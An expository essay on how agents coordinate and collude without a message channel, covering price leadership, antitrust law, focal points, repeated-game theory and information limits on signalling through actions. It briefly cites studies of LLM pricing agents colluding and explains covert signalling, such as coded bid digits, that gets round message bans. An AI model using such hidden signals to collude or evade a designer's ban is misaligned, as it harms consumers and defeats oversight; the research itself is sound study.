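# Coordination Through Public Actions Without a Message Channel

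## What coordinating through actions means

Agents who cannot send each other messages can still coordinate if each sees what the others do. A price, a bid or a move in a game can serve as a proposal, an acceptance, or a punishment for departing from the arrangement. Economists have studied this mostly in markets with few sellers, at least since Edward Chamberlin discussed it in 1933. The subject has drawn wider interest now that software sets prices and places bids, because a designer can stop these programs from messaging each other and still leave each able to observe the others' actions.

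The standard example is a pair of petrol stations. *Communication Among Competitors* (Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield, 1997) places them across the street from each other at the main crossing of a small town. They sell the same fuel, have the same capacity, and show their prices on large signs that the owners can change in seconds. Almost every driver buys from the cheaper station. The owners never talk. One morning, one of them raises the price and waits.

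The second owner sees only a new price on a sign, which could mean several things. Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, an American appeals court's ruling on mobile operators' prices, lists some reasons a rival might follow an increase: the leader may know something about demand, may be raising money to improve the product, or may lower its price again and win back lost customers if nobody follows. The second owner does not need to know which is true. Matching the increase brings in half the drivers at a better margin for as long as both prices hold, while staying low brings in all of them only until the first owner reverses the increase. The same reasoning discourages price cuts, since each owner expects the other to match a cut before many drivers have noticed it.

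The longer the second owner takes to respond, the more money the first owner loses. Suppose each station sells 400 litres an hour and earns 5 cents on each, or $20 an hour. The first owner adds 3 cents and loses every customer for an hour, forgoing $20. If the second owner then matches the price and drivers buy as much as before, each station earns $32 an hour. That is $12 more than before, so the first owner makes up the loss in an hour and forty minutes. If the second owner took ten hours to respond, the loss would be $200 and the recovery would take almost seventeen hours. For this reason, the economist Joseph Harrington, in *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), treats a short lag as the condition for anyone to lead at all. In *White v. R.M. Packer Co*, a ruling about petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, Lynch (2011) concluded that a leader there "risks little", because an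 owner whom nobody follows can drop the price again at once.

### The terms

The price rise is a *public action*, a move made for its own effect that other agents can observe. A *message channel*, such as a telephone, chat window or shared file, is any means for agents to send each other words or symbols that have no direct effect on payoffs. A *message ban* is a rule or design that removes the message channel but leaves the actions visible. When one firm moves its price first and the others follow, economists call it *price leadership*.

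*Cheap talk* means messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects* (2012) gives the example of large American airlines that announced future fares through a shared computer system and could withdraw them before they took effect. Some economists expect a rational rival to ignore such announcements, since the speaker may gain by lying. Others answer that competitors can often check an announced plan later and punish a false one. By contrast, drivers pay the price on a petrol station's sign, and an owner who raises it alone loses sales, which gives a rival some reason to take the increase seriously.

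A *signal* is an action chosen partly for what an observer will learn from it. The business scholar Michael Porter defined the word more broadly, as any action that indicates a competitor's intentions or situation (quoted in Page, *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, 2017). Under the narrower definition, a station owner who raises the price only because wholesale fuel costs more has not signalled, even if the owner across the street learns something from the increase.

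*Coordination* is the choice of compatible actions. Drivers who all keep to the right coordinate without harming anyone. *Collusion* is coordination that harms a third party, in the example the motorists who pay more. It is *explicit* when the agents reach it through messages or an agreement in words, and *tacit* when they sustain it without exchanging messages. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar line between communication on a side channel and the use of public market information alone. Lawyers and many economists use "tacit" more broadly. In the lectures *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*, Harrington (2021) classifies collusion through public announcements as tacit, and even collusion by full private agreement if nobody has direct evidence of the agreement. A legal article about "tacit" collusion may therefore describe firms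 that communicated extensively.

### Three routes to the same outcome

Two sellers may reach the same high price in different ways, and what a ban on messages between them can achieve depends on how they reached it.

One way to coordinate is by *convergence*, where agents pass no information to each other but reason alike or see the same *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. Two sellers who run the same program on the same data could arrive at the same price without observing each other. Legal price ceilings can also act as focal points. Harrington cites a Greek rule that capped markups on fruit and vegetables at 8–12% for wholesalers and 20–35% for supermarkets. After the government repealed it, average retail prices of the affected products fell by 6% relative to products outside the rule. Apparently sellers had been using the ceiling as a target. It is unclear from the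 price drop alone why they kept to it, though fear of a price war may have helped.

Agents can also coordinate through *reward and punishment*, in which each agent responds to the others' past moves, keeping its price high while they do and cutting it when they cut. The petrol stations work this way, and so did the pricing programs that competed in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The programs learned by trial and error, with no instruction to collude and no message channel. When one of them undercut, prices fell for a while, then gradually returned to their old level.

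In *signalling through actions*, an agent uses a move to convey information to another agent. The clearest example, also from Harrington's lectures, is the American spectrum auctions of 1994–98. Each licence had a three-digit number. A bidder called Mercury wanted its competitor High Plains to stop bidding on licence 264, and High Plains had long been the top bidder on licence 013. In round 121 Mercury bid on both licences, and its bid on 013 ended in 264 while its bid on 264 ended in 013. The last three digits of a bid of several million dollars have almost no influence on who wins, but High Plains could read them as an offer and a threat.

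An experimenter can tell the routes apart by interfering with what the agents see. If the agents can no longer observe or remember each other's past prices, convergence should survive, but reward and punishment should collapse. Calvano and colleagues apply this test to an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which programs with no memory of past actions held back output, and so kept prices up, even more than programs with memory. Punishment cannot explain that result, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs without memory had failed to learn their best strategy. The experimenter can also force one agent to cut its price. If the others retaliate and prices then return to a high level, that points to reward and punishment. To test for signals hidden in the digits, the experimenter can round every bid to the nearest thousand, which wipes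 out the code and leaves the stakes nearly unchanged. Harrington proposes that investigators who have only records look for a statistical link between the last digits of one bidder's offers and what the other bidders do, and then for lower winning bids.

Real cases combine these routes to coordination. The first petrol station's price rise is a signal, the chance that its owner will lower the price again is a threat of punishment, and a round number on the sign may be a focal point.

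### Measuring how far prices have risen

Researchers need a scale on which to compare markets, and most of them build it from two benchmarks. The *competitive price* is the price when each firm best responds to the others in a single round, with no thought of tomorrow; economists call it the Bertrand–Nash price. The *monopoly price* is the one that maximizes the firms' joint profit. The *collusion index* is the share of the gap between the two profits that the firms capture:

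collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) credits the index to Calvano and colleagues and applies it to a market where a unit costs $1 to supply, the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a two-firm market with the same prices, rounded, in which each firm earns 44.6 under competition and 67.5 under monopoly. If each firm earns 60, the index is (60 − 44.6) / (67.5 − 44.6), or about 0.67, which means the firms have captured about two thirds of the extra profit over competition that a perfect cartel would earn.

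Some studies, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), use prices instead of profits in the formula, which can give a very different result. If both firms in the same market charge $1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price version gives 0.50 and the profit version gives about 0.71, because profit climbs steeply at first and flattens out near its peak. The gap becomes much larger above the monopoly price. At $2.35, so many customers have left that each firm's profit is back to 44.6 and the profit index is zero, as if the firms were competing hard. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) addresses this by putting overpriced markets in a separate category. An index figure is easier to trust when the actual prices are reported with it.

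A high index does not prove collusion either, because sellers can also end up with high prices by mistake, as the forgetful programs did. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* therefore goes too far in treating profits above the competitive level as something only collusion can produce. Calvano and colleagues also require evidence of a scheme of reward and punishment. Outside the laboratory, an auditor would probably not know the competitive and monopoly benchmarks needed to calculate the index, as *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out.

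### From private words to public actions

Harrington sorts the methods firms use to coordinate into private announcements, public announcements and public actions. Each type uses fewer words than the one before.

Firms communicate most directly when they talk in private. At a dinner for six estate agencies in 1974, the host, Foley, announced a rise in commission from 6% to 7%, and many of those present adopted the new rate over the following months. Less directly, a firm can speak publicly about its own plans or its rivals' conduct. In October 2008, the airline AirTran told investors on an earnings call that it would rather follow than lead, and that it would strongly consider charging for the first checked bag if Delta did. A Delta vice-president then raised an estimate of the chance that AirTran would match such a fee from 50% to 90%. In November, both airlines announced a $15 fee, starting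 on the same day.

Public actions include pricing policies as well as single prices and bids. General Electric and Westinghouse, both convicted of explicit collusion in 1960, fought a price war that halved the price of turbine generators. In 1963 General Electric published a price book, announced the multiplier it would apply to the book, and stopped giving discounts. This would have been foolish under competition, because Westinghouse could have undercut every posted price. Westinghouse copied the policy instead, and the two companies quoted identical book prices and multipliers for the next twelve years.

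A message ban rules out private talks and public announcements, leaving firms only their public actions. Harrington argues that public announcements are less likely than private talks to produce working collusion, but also less likely to end in a conviction. Among public actions, he thinks a court can deal with coded digits in bids, which have almost no use to a bidder except to carry the code. He sees no remedy for a signal that is also an ordinary price or bid.

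### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three words as *agreement*. Sellers who only watch each other and charge the same high price have not made an agreement. Judges defend this rule on mostly practical grounds. To forbid parallel pricing, a court would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors will react, and nobody knows how to write that order. Posner adds that sellers might have to prove that their prices only cover their costs, which would turn antitrust law into price regulation, and that a newcomer who charged the going price would be breaking the law. Carlton and colleagues worry that a ban on posted prices would hamper petrol stations and also deprive drivers of the signs. Under this rule, the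 Martha's Vineyard stations won their case, although their prices had averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod and transport accounted for only 21 cents of the difference. Lynch found that the evidence fitted independent decisions as well as it fitted a conspiracy. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow thinks the law should cover such conduct, and Posner argued for that until 2014.

The boundary between lawful and unlawful coordination is blurry. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, uses two adjacent petrol stations as his example of lawful parallel pricing. He places "concerted action", where firms communicate their intentions but never expressly agree, in a grey area. Page would call some of this an unlawful tacit agreement, provided that a firm has communicated its intentions and its rivals have responded through their actions. The older test, a "meeting of minds",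 does not help much. Page quotes the economist Jonathan Baker's observation that two firms which raise their prices, each expecting the other to do the same, have already reached an understanding "by communicating solely through their pricing actions". European law has a separate category, "concerted practice", for cooperation that stops short of an agreement. The OECD paper notes that this category also leaves companies free to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

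## How theory says agents can agree without messages

Antitrust law is mainly concerned with how firms reach an arrangement. Economists have mostly studied whether an arrangement would last once firms had reached it, and Harrington points out that they have largely neglected how firms reach one. Agents who cannot talk face both problems. They have to settle on one plan out of many, and then each has to keep to that plan even though it would gain by breaking it.

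Firms may find it easy to settle on a price but hard to detect cheating, or the reverse. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes an industry with standard technology and nearly identical goods, where each firm can work out the monopoly price by itself. If prices are secret, though, no firm can tell whether the others are charging it. Where goods differ and everyone sees every price, firms can easily spot a price cut but may not know whether it counts as cheating. For example, they cannot ask each other whether a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding.

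### Settling on a plan

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, give the example of a telephone call that breaks off. Each person can ring back or wait. If both ring, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, neither gets a call. The call resumes only when one rings and the other waits, and it hardly matters who does which. Either way round is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own action. The payoffs alone give no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other.

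The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people consider more than the payoffs and look for a focal point, a choice that stands out to all of them. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon, although noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40. Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so people from another city might have chosen a different place. A focal point depends on what the players have in common, and on each of them knowing that the others have it too.

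Focal points can work even when the players want somewhat different things. Suppose one plan gives Ann 3 and Bob 2, another gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, and both get nothing if they choose different plans. If the plan that favours Ann is the obvious one, Bob does better to accept 2 than to hold out for 3 and risk getting nothing. Two sellers with different costs are in a similar position, because each would like a different high price but both prefer either one to a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues suspect that when costs differ a great deal, no price stands out to everyone.

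### Players who share a goal but no labels

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players can coordinate when no option stands out. The players want exactly the same thing and play the same game many times. In the simplest version, two players choose among several options. Both earn 1 in every round in which they pick the same option and nothing otherwise. They see each other's past choices but cannot communicate in any other way. They have no shared names for the options, so they cannot follow a rule like "take the left one". They are also interchangeable, so they cannot use a rule like "the older one gives way". At first, then, they can only choose at random.

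With two doors, each player tosses a coin, and they match half the time. After a mismatch, they will mismatch again if both stay or both switch. Any reason for one player to stay applies equally to the other, so the best they can do is toss again. They take two rounds on average to match, and the chance that they still haven't matched after five is about 3%. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way and blocking each other.

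A third door makes the task easier. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they don't, they have opened two different doors, and both can now identify the third as "the door neither of us chose", a label they lacked before the first round. Both can then take that door in round two. The expected wait is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds, and the wait never exceeds two rounds.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm credit these two solutions to Haller and Crawford and work out the rest:

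| Number of options | Shortest expected wait, in rounds | Latest round in which players can guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | no guarantee |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | no guarantee |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

With an odd number of identical doors, two players who can only watch each other are guaranteed to meet if they keep choosing untried doors, because each mismatch uses up two doors and a single one remains at the end. With an even number, they can run out of untried doors without meeting. With six or more doors, they meet faster on average if, after a first mismatch, each player tosses a coin to choose between the two doors they opened, and repeats this until they meet. With *m* doors, the expected number of rounds is then 1 + (1 − 1/*m*) × 2 = 3 − 2/*m*, which is below three however many doors there are.

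These results rely on strong assumptions. The players have no conflict of interest, both see every choice perfectly, and both work out the same best rule.

Goyal and Janssen doubt that two players with two options can rely on their first match as a precedent. Haller and Crawford have the players repeat the match, but alternating between the options would work equally well, since "the other option" is now as clear a description as "the same option". One player might therefore repeat while the other alternates. A longer run of matches does not solve this in principle, because any finite record fits infinitely many rules. The problem does not arise with three options, because after a match the players still cannot tell the other two apart, so repeating is the only rule that is sure to work.

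Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that the best rule is unique for every number of options except four, so rational players should find it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their version of the game ends at the first match and the players never have to decide what to do next. When the game continues, Goyal and Janssen seem right that logic alone does not oblige players to follow a precedent. They conclude that players need an existing convention before they can learn a new one. The convention needed here, "if it worked, do it again", is modest. Harrington cites the philosopher David Lewis for the view that people tend to repeat what succeeded unless they have a strong reason not to.

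Haller and Crawford found games in which players should sometimes begin with a *dominated* action, one that earns less than some alternative whatever the other player does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. For example, suppose two players are trying to open the same door out of a hundred identical ones, and either can sit out a round for a small fee. Sitting out is dominated, because opening any door avoids the fee and might produce a match. But if one player sits out while the other opens a door, that door is the only one anyone has used, so both can choose it in the next round.

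Suppose each player tosses a coin in round one to decide whether to sit out or open a door at random. If both sit out, they repeat this. If they open different doors, each tosses a coin to choose between those two. The expected wait falls from 2.98 rounds to 2.66. Each player sits out two thirds of a round on average, so if they value all rounds equally, the scheme is worthwhile when the fee is less than about half of what a match earns. A petrol station owner who gives up an hour's customers to show a higher price makes a similar investment, though with a rival rather than a partner.

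### Keeping to the plan

Two players who both want to match have no reason to switch once they have agreed on a door, but sellers who have settled on a high price could each earn more by undercutting the rest. As with the two petrol stations, fear that rivals will respond to a price cut holds the sellers back, but only if they care enough about future profit.

Economists express how much a firm cares about future profit with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar next round as much as 90 cents now. The discount factor can also account for the chance that the market will not exist next round.

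Suppose all firms charge the monopoly price, and that after any cut they all go back to the competitive price for good, a plan known as the *grim trigger*. Write *d* for the discount factor. A firm that keeps to the plan earns the monopoly profit in every round, and the sum of that stream is

monopoly profit / (1 − *d*)

A firm that undercuts earns the deviation profit once and the competitive profit in every later round:

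deviation profit + *d* × competitive profit / (1 − *d*)

Keeping to the plan pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and collecting the terms in *d* gives the patience condition:

*d* ≥ (deviation profit − monopoly profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The numerator is what a firm gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus what the firm then loses per round of punishment. When the gain is small compared with the loss, even an impatient firm will keep to the plan.

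The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which language models play in an experiment, provides numbers. Four firms each pay 1 to supply a unit. If firm *i* charges *p*ᵢ, it sells

*q*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of exp((2 − *p*ⱼ)/0.25) over all four firms)

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of 1.33 each firm earns 0.0815 a round, and at the monopoly price of 2.05 each earns 0.2011. Now let one firm cut its price while the other three stay at 2.05. Its best choice is about 1.605. The exponential term is then 4.86 for the firm that cuts and 0.81 for each rival, so the firm sells 4.86 / (1 + 4.86 + 3 × 0.81), or 0.587 units, about three times as many as before. At a margin of 0.605 it earns 0.355. The threshold is

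(0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

Four firms can therefore hold the monopoly price if each values a dollar next round at 56 cents or more today. With two firms and the same demand and costs, the threshold is about 39 cents. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that each extra firm makes collusion harder because it reduces every firm's share of the collusive profit and leaves more customers for a cheating firm to take.

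A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet if rounds are short and rivals respond at once, but delay makes it harder. If the others need *k* rounds to respond, a firm that cheats earns the deviation profit *k* times, and the condition becomes *dᵏ* ≥ 0.56. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can then hold the monopoly price only if they respond within five rounds. A short lag thus protects the firm that keeps its price high as well as the firm that first raises it. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the American government took advantage of the effect of delay by buying vaccines in bulk. This made each auction more valuable and the next one more distant, so suppliers had more to gain from undercutting and less to fear from retaliation.

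A threat works only if the firms would carry it out. They would go back to the competitive price, because at that price each firm is doing the best it can given what the others charge. Punishing forever is harsher than necessary. In the four-firm market, a firm that cheats gains 0.154 and then loses 0.120 in each round of competitive prices, so one round of punishment is never enough, but two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.74. Prices set by the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues fell and then recovered in this general pattern.

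The threshold also depends on other features of the market. Firms find it harder to hold a high price at the peak of a boom, because a firm that undercuts its rivals can take many customers now and has fewer to lose later. A firm with unusually low costs gains more from undercutting and has less to fear from a price war.

### Why patience does not pick a plan

Under the grim trigger, four firms with a discount factor of 0.6 can sustain the monopoly price of 2.05. They can also sustain 1.70, which requires a discount factor of only 0.33, or any other price between the competitive and monopoly levels. They could let one firm sell more than the rest, or take turns charging the lowest price. They could also charge the competitive price forever, since no firm gains by raising its price alone if the others will never follow.

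The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. As with the monopoly price, a patient player loses more from later punishment than it gains by breaking the plan once.

The patience condition tells an economist whether collusion can last, but not whether it will happen. For it to happen, sellers must also settle on the same price and the same response to cheating, and there are too many candidates for them to do so easily. Harrington notes that Edward Chamberlin thought collusion would arise naturally in a market with few sellers, because each would see that a price cut invites retaliation. That reasoning doesn't explain how sellers would settle on one candidate, and *On Tacit versus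 Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) says there is "no formal 'meta-theory'" of how players come to choose a single equilibrium. Firms that can talk can discuss which one to choose, while those that cannot must rely on focal points, precedent, or trial and error.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can sometimes learn one another's plans by watching. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If those initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict each other well and end up close to an equilibrium.

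Goyal and Janssen object that the condition assumes more than it seems to. A player who always chooses right may have a partner who is convinced that this player will soon switch to left for good. If the partner thinks in every round that the switch is more likely than not to come in that round, the partner will keep choosing left, and the two will never match. There are so many possible strategies that a player can give positive probability to only a tiny fraction of them. To include the one their partner is actually using, players need a shared idea of which strategies are normal, which is again a kind of convention. Kalai and Lehrer's players may also learn to play an equilibrium that is no use to them, such as choosing at random forever.

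### Leading without an agreed price

*A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding* (Harrington, 2017) examines how far firms can coordinate when they share only part of a plan. In its model, every firm believes that the others will at least match a price increase, up to the highest price the firms could sustain, and that all will return to competitive prices if any firm fails to match such an increase. Each firm also knows that the others believe this. They do not share an understanding of who will raise the price first, when, or by how much. All firms see all prices, know the market, and maximize long-run profit.

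Under these assumptions the price stays below the best one that the same firms could sustain with a complete plan. With a complete plan they could all move at once. Without one, somebody has to go first and lose customers until the others follow. A firm that considers a small further increase weighs this loss against the profit from having everyone at the higher price later. The increase stops being worthwhile when

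(effect of its own price on its profit) + *d* × (effect of its rivals' prices on its profit) = 0

When *d* is 0, meaning the firm doesn't value the future, the formula gives the competitive price. As *d* approaches 1, it gives the monopoly price.

Harrington shows that no firm will lead beyond this point in the hope that a rival will take the next step. The argument starts at the highest sustainable price. No firm will raise its price to that level, because no rival would go higher and the leader's only gain would come from being matched. Since every firm knows this, none will lead to the price one cent lower either, and the same reasoning applies at each lower price until the one where the formula holds.

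Firms that rely on price leadership can end up with much lower prices than firms with a complete plan. In a 2011 numerical example by Harrington, firms have a discount factor of 0.7, the competitive price is 0.91 and the monopoly price is 5.00. Firms with a complete plan could sustain a price of 4.47, but price leadership takes them only to 2.13, less than a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The gap is widest for moderately patient firms, because very impatient firms cannot sustain high prices in either case and very patient firms are willing to lead prices almost to the monopoly level.

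By the same formula, the leader in the four-firm market stops at about 1.67 when the discount factor is 0.56, although firms that patient could just sustain 2.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader stops at 1.99 and the shortfall hardly matters. Firms that see and answer each other's prices several times a day have discount factors very close to 1, so this limit is unlikely to protect their customers much.

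The limit also applies only when firms are raising their prices. Firms that start at a price between the leader's stopping point and the best sustainable price can stay there. And if one firm is much more patient than the others, it may be willing to raise its price to any level the others will follow, in which case the firms lose nothing by lacking a complete plan.

Harrington notes that the shared belief alone limits how high the price can go but does not guarantee any increase, since each firm may wait for another to bear the cost of raising its price first. To show that prices do rise, Harrington adds assumptions about what firms expect at the start and then applies Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Goyal and Janssen's objection to that theorem therefore applies here too, but less strongly, because firms that already expect matching have far fewer strategies to consider.

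Harrington suggests that the belief that rivals will match a price increase could come from a public statement, a costly change in pricing policy such as General Electric's, or the experience of one increase that rivals matched. A message ban would remove the public statement.

In a theory W. Bentley MacLeod published in 1985, firms announce price changes before making them, and everyone knows that a firm will carry out its announcement. Under a few assumptions about how rivals respond, they match any announced change, and identical firms reach the full monopoly price. Because firms announce first, none has to charge more than its rivals while it waits for them to respond.

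### When each firm sees only its own sales

Everything so far assumes *public observation*, where all firms see the same record of past prices. Awaya and Krishna note that, under this assumption, messages do not enlarge the set of profits that firms can sustain at a given level of patience. Every firm already has all the relevant facts, so firms have nothing to tell each other about what happened. Messages can still help them choose a plan, though not keep to it.

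Under *private observation*, each firm has only its own noisy evidence. In 1964 the economist George Stigler described such a market, in which sellers offer secret discounts and each firm sees only its own sales. When its sales drop, a firm cannot tell whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. If it punishes too rarely, its rivals will cheat, but if it punishes every drop, a fall in demand alone will start a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore think that temporary price wars make more sense here than permanent ones.

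Awaya and Krishna prove that messages can let firms in a market of this kind earn more than they could without them. They assume two firms whose sales are very noisy but move together as long as both charge similar prices. When one firm undercuts the other, their sales become less correlated. Without messages, the firms cannot detect this change, because neither sees the other's sales. A firm could cut its price permanently, and its rival could hardly respond, because the rival's lost sales would look so much like ordinary bad luck. This limits what the firms can earn under any arrangement without messages.

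Suppose now that after each round both firms say whether their sales were high or low. They charge the monopoly price as long as the two reports agree, and switch permanently to the competitive price as soon as they differ. The reports are cheap talk, so a firm that has cut its price is free to lie. But to avoid punishment it has to give the same report as its rival, and after the cut its own sales are a poor guide to the rival's report. The scheme still catches a cheat less than half the time in any one round, but that is enough to deter cheating when the punishment lasts forever.

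In Awaya and Krishna's numerical example, the discount factor is 0.7, and each firm earns 3,600 at monopoly prices and 3,200 under competition. Honest reports disagree in about one round in ten, so the firms eventually start a price war by accident. With this included, each firm can expect to average 3,524 with messages. Without messages, the most each firm can average falls towards 3,375 as sales become noisier. These profits correspond to a collusion index of 0.81 with messages and at most 0.44 without.

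These figures hold only if sales are extremely noisy. Firms are guaranteed to do better by talking only when the standard deviation of the logarithm of sales is above about 200, compared with roughly 0.7 in a market where sales often doubled or halved. Awaya and Krishna acknowledge that the cap is generous, so messages may well help in much calmer markets, but their proof does not cover them. They find some support in real cartels, citing sugar refiners who met every week and producers of citric acid, lysine and graphite electrodes who exchanged their sales figures.

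The economist Takuo Sugaya proved in 2013 that the folk theorem holds under very general forms of private observation even when players cannot communicate. This is consistent with Awaya and Krishna's result because they fix the firms' patience and let the noise grow, while Sugaya fixes the noise and lets patience grow. In part of Sugaya's proof, players pass information to each other through their actions. For example, a firm can report its sales by varying its price, as long as it is patient enough to bear the cost of doing so.

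## How much information an action can carry

A price that carries a report is usually not the most profitable one, so a firm gives up some profit to pass on information. In Sugaya's proof, firms are so patient that this loss hardly matters to them, but it does matter to less patient agents. Information theory, the mathematics of codes and channels, gives the exact size of the loss in a few simple settings.

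The unit of information is the *bit*, which is what one toss of a fair coin holds. Four equally likely outcomes hold two bits, since it takes two tosses to label them all, and a random three-digit number like Mercury's bid endings holds about ten. Predictable events hold less. *Entropy* is the average information in an outcome or, as Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains it, the average amount we lack before we see the outcome. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the entropy is

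H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This gives 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 for one that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0.08 at 99%.

The same measure applies to actions. Suppose a petrol station owner always charges the most profitable price, and the owner across the street knows enough to work out that price in advance. The second owner then learns nothing new from the sign. To convey anything, the first owner must sometimes charge a different price, and loses money by doing so.

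### The coin-guessing game

Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2003), in *Online Matching Pennies*, studied this trade-off in a game between a "prophet" and a "follower". Experimenters have since run the game with people in a laboratory. Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, calls the players Alice and Bob. Each round has one fair coin toss. Just before it, Alice and Bob simultaneously guess the result, and they win only if both are right. Alice knows the whole sequence of tosses in advance, while Bob sees only past tosses and guesses. They may agree on a plan before Alice learns the sequence, but once play begins they can communicate only through their guesses.

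If Alice simply guesses right every time, Bob learns nothing about future tosses and is right half the time. The team scores 0.5.

They do better if Alice uses every odd round to signal the next toss. In round one she guesses whatever the coin will show in round two, and Bob copies that guess in round two. They repeat this in each later pair of rounds, so they win every even round. In odd rounds Alice's guess is unrelated to the current toss, so she and Bob are each right half the time. They win a quarter of those rounds, and their average win rate is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625.

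This plan wastes some of Alice's guesses. When Bob is going to be wrong, the round is lost whatever Alice does, so she can use her guess as a signal without giving up a win. Finch describes a three-round plan that takes advantage of this. In each block of three rounds, Bob guesses the side that comes up most often in that block all three times. Alice has to tell him which side that is during the previous block.

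In three quarters of blocks, the coin splits two to one. Bob guesses wrong once, Alice uses that round to signal the next majority, and they win the other two rounds. In the remaining quarter, all three tosses are the same and Bob is never wrong, so Alice has to signal in the third round. Her signal matches the toss half the time, so they win 2.5 rounds on average. Bob can always tell which guess was the signal, because it is in the round he guessed wrong or, if he guessed all three correctly, in the third round. The score is (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 2.5) / 3, or about 0.708.

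### Why the score stops at 0.81

Longer blocks raise the score further, but only up to a limit, which a counting argument gives. Suppose a list records, for each round, whether both players were right, only Alice was, only Bob was, or neither was. Anyone who knows the team's plan can rebuild the whole game from this list. The plan fixes Bob's first guess, so the first entry reveals the first toss and Alice's first guess. These determine Bob's second guess, and so on. Different sequences of tosses therefore always produce different lists. Since the tosses hold one bit per round, the list must hold at least one bit per round.

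A list with many wins cannot hold that much. If the team wins a share *x* of the rounds, recording which rounds it won takes at most H(*x*) bits per round. In the lost rounds, a share 1 − *x* of the total, the list also records which of three kinds of loss occurred, and that takes at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, each time. The highest possible score is the *x* at which the two amounts add up to exactly one bit:

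H(*x*) + (1 − *x*) log₂ 3 = 1

At a score of 0.7 the left side is 1.36, so the list is more than large enough. At 0.9 the left side is 0.63, so the team cannot reach that score. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.8107, and the team can get as close to that score as it likes by using long enough blocks.

At the optimum, the three kinds of loss are equally common, at about 6.3% of rounds each. Although Alice knows every toss, she guesses wrong in 12.6% of rounds. Bob is also wrong in half of those rounds, so her mistake changes the result only in the other half, which the team would otherwise have won.

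### The general condition

The same reasoning applies to any game in which one player knows more and both players' actions affect the payoff. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, write the condition as

H(*A* | *X*, *B*) ≥ I(*X*; *B*)

Here *X* is the toss, *A* is Alice's guess and *B* is Bob's. The left side is the entropy of Alice's guess given the toss and Bob's guess, which measures how much her guess can still vary once the current round's toss and Bob's guess are fixed. The right side is the information that Bob's guesses contain about the tosses. Bob cannot use more information than Alice can send through this remaining variation in her guesses.

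With optimal play in the coin game, Bob is right in 87.4% of rounds, which requires 0.45 bits per round. Alice can choose freely in the 12.6% of rounds that Bob gets wrong, which supplies 0.13 bits. The other 0.33 bits come from the rounds he gets right. Alice deliberately makes a mistake in about one in fourteen of these, and the timing of her mistakes carries information because it is hard to predict.

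Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez (2006) developed the general theory in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*. According to Wittur, they proved that a team can produce a long-run pattern of play if and only if the pattern satisfies the condition. Their model requires Nature's moves to be independent from round to round. Wittur relaxes this requirement and lets the payoff depend on the previous round as well as the current one, as it does when today's price affects tomorrow's sales or a competitor's next price. A similar condition still holds, though Wittur's proof that teams can reach the limit covers a narrower set of cases.

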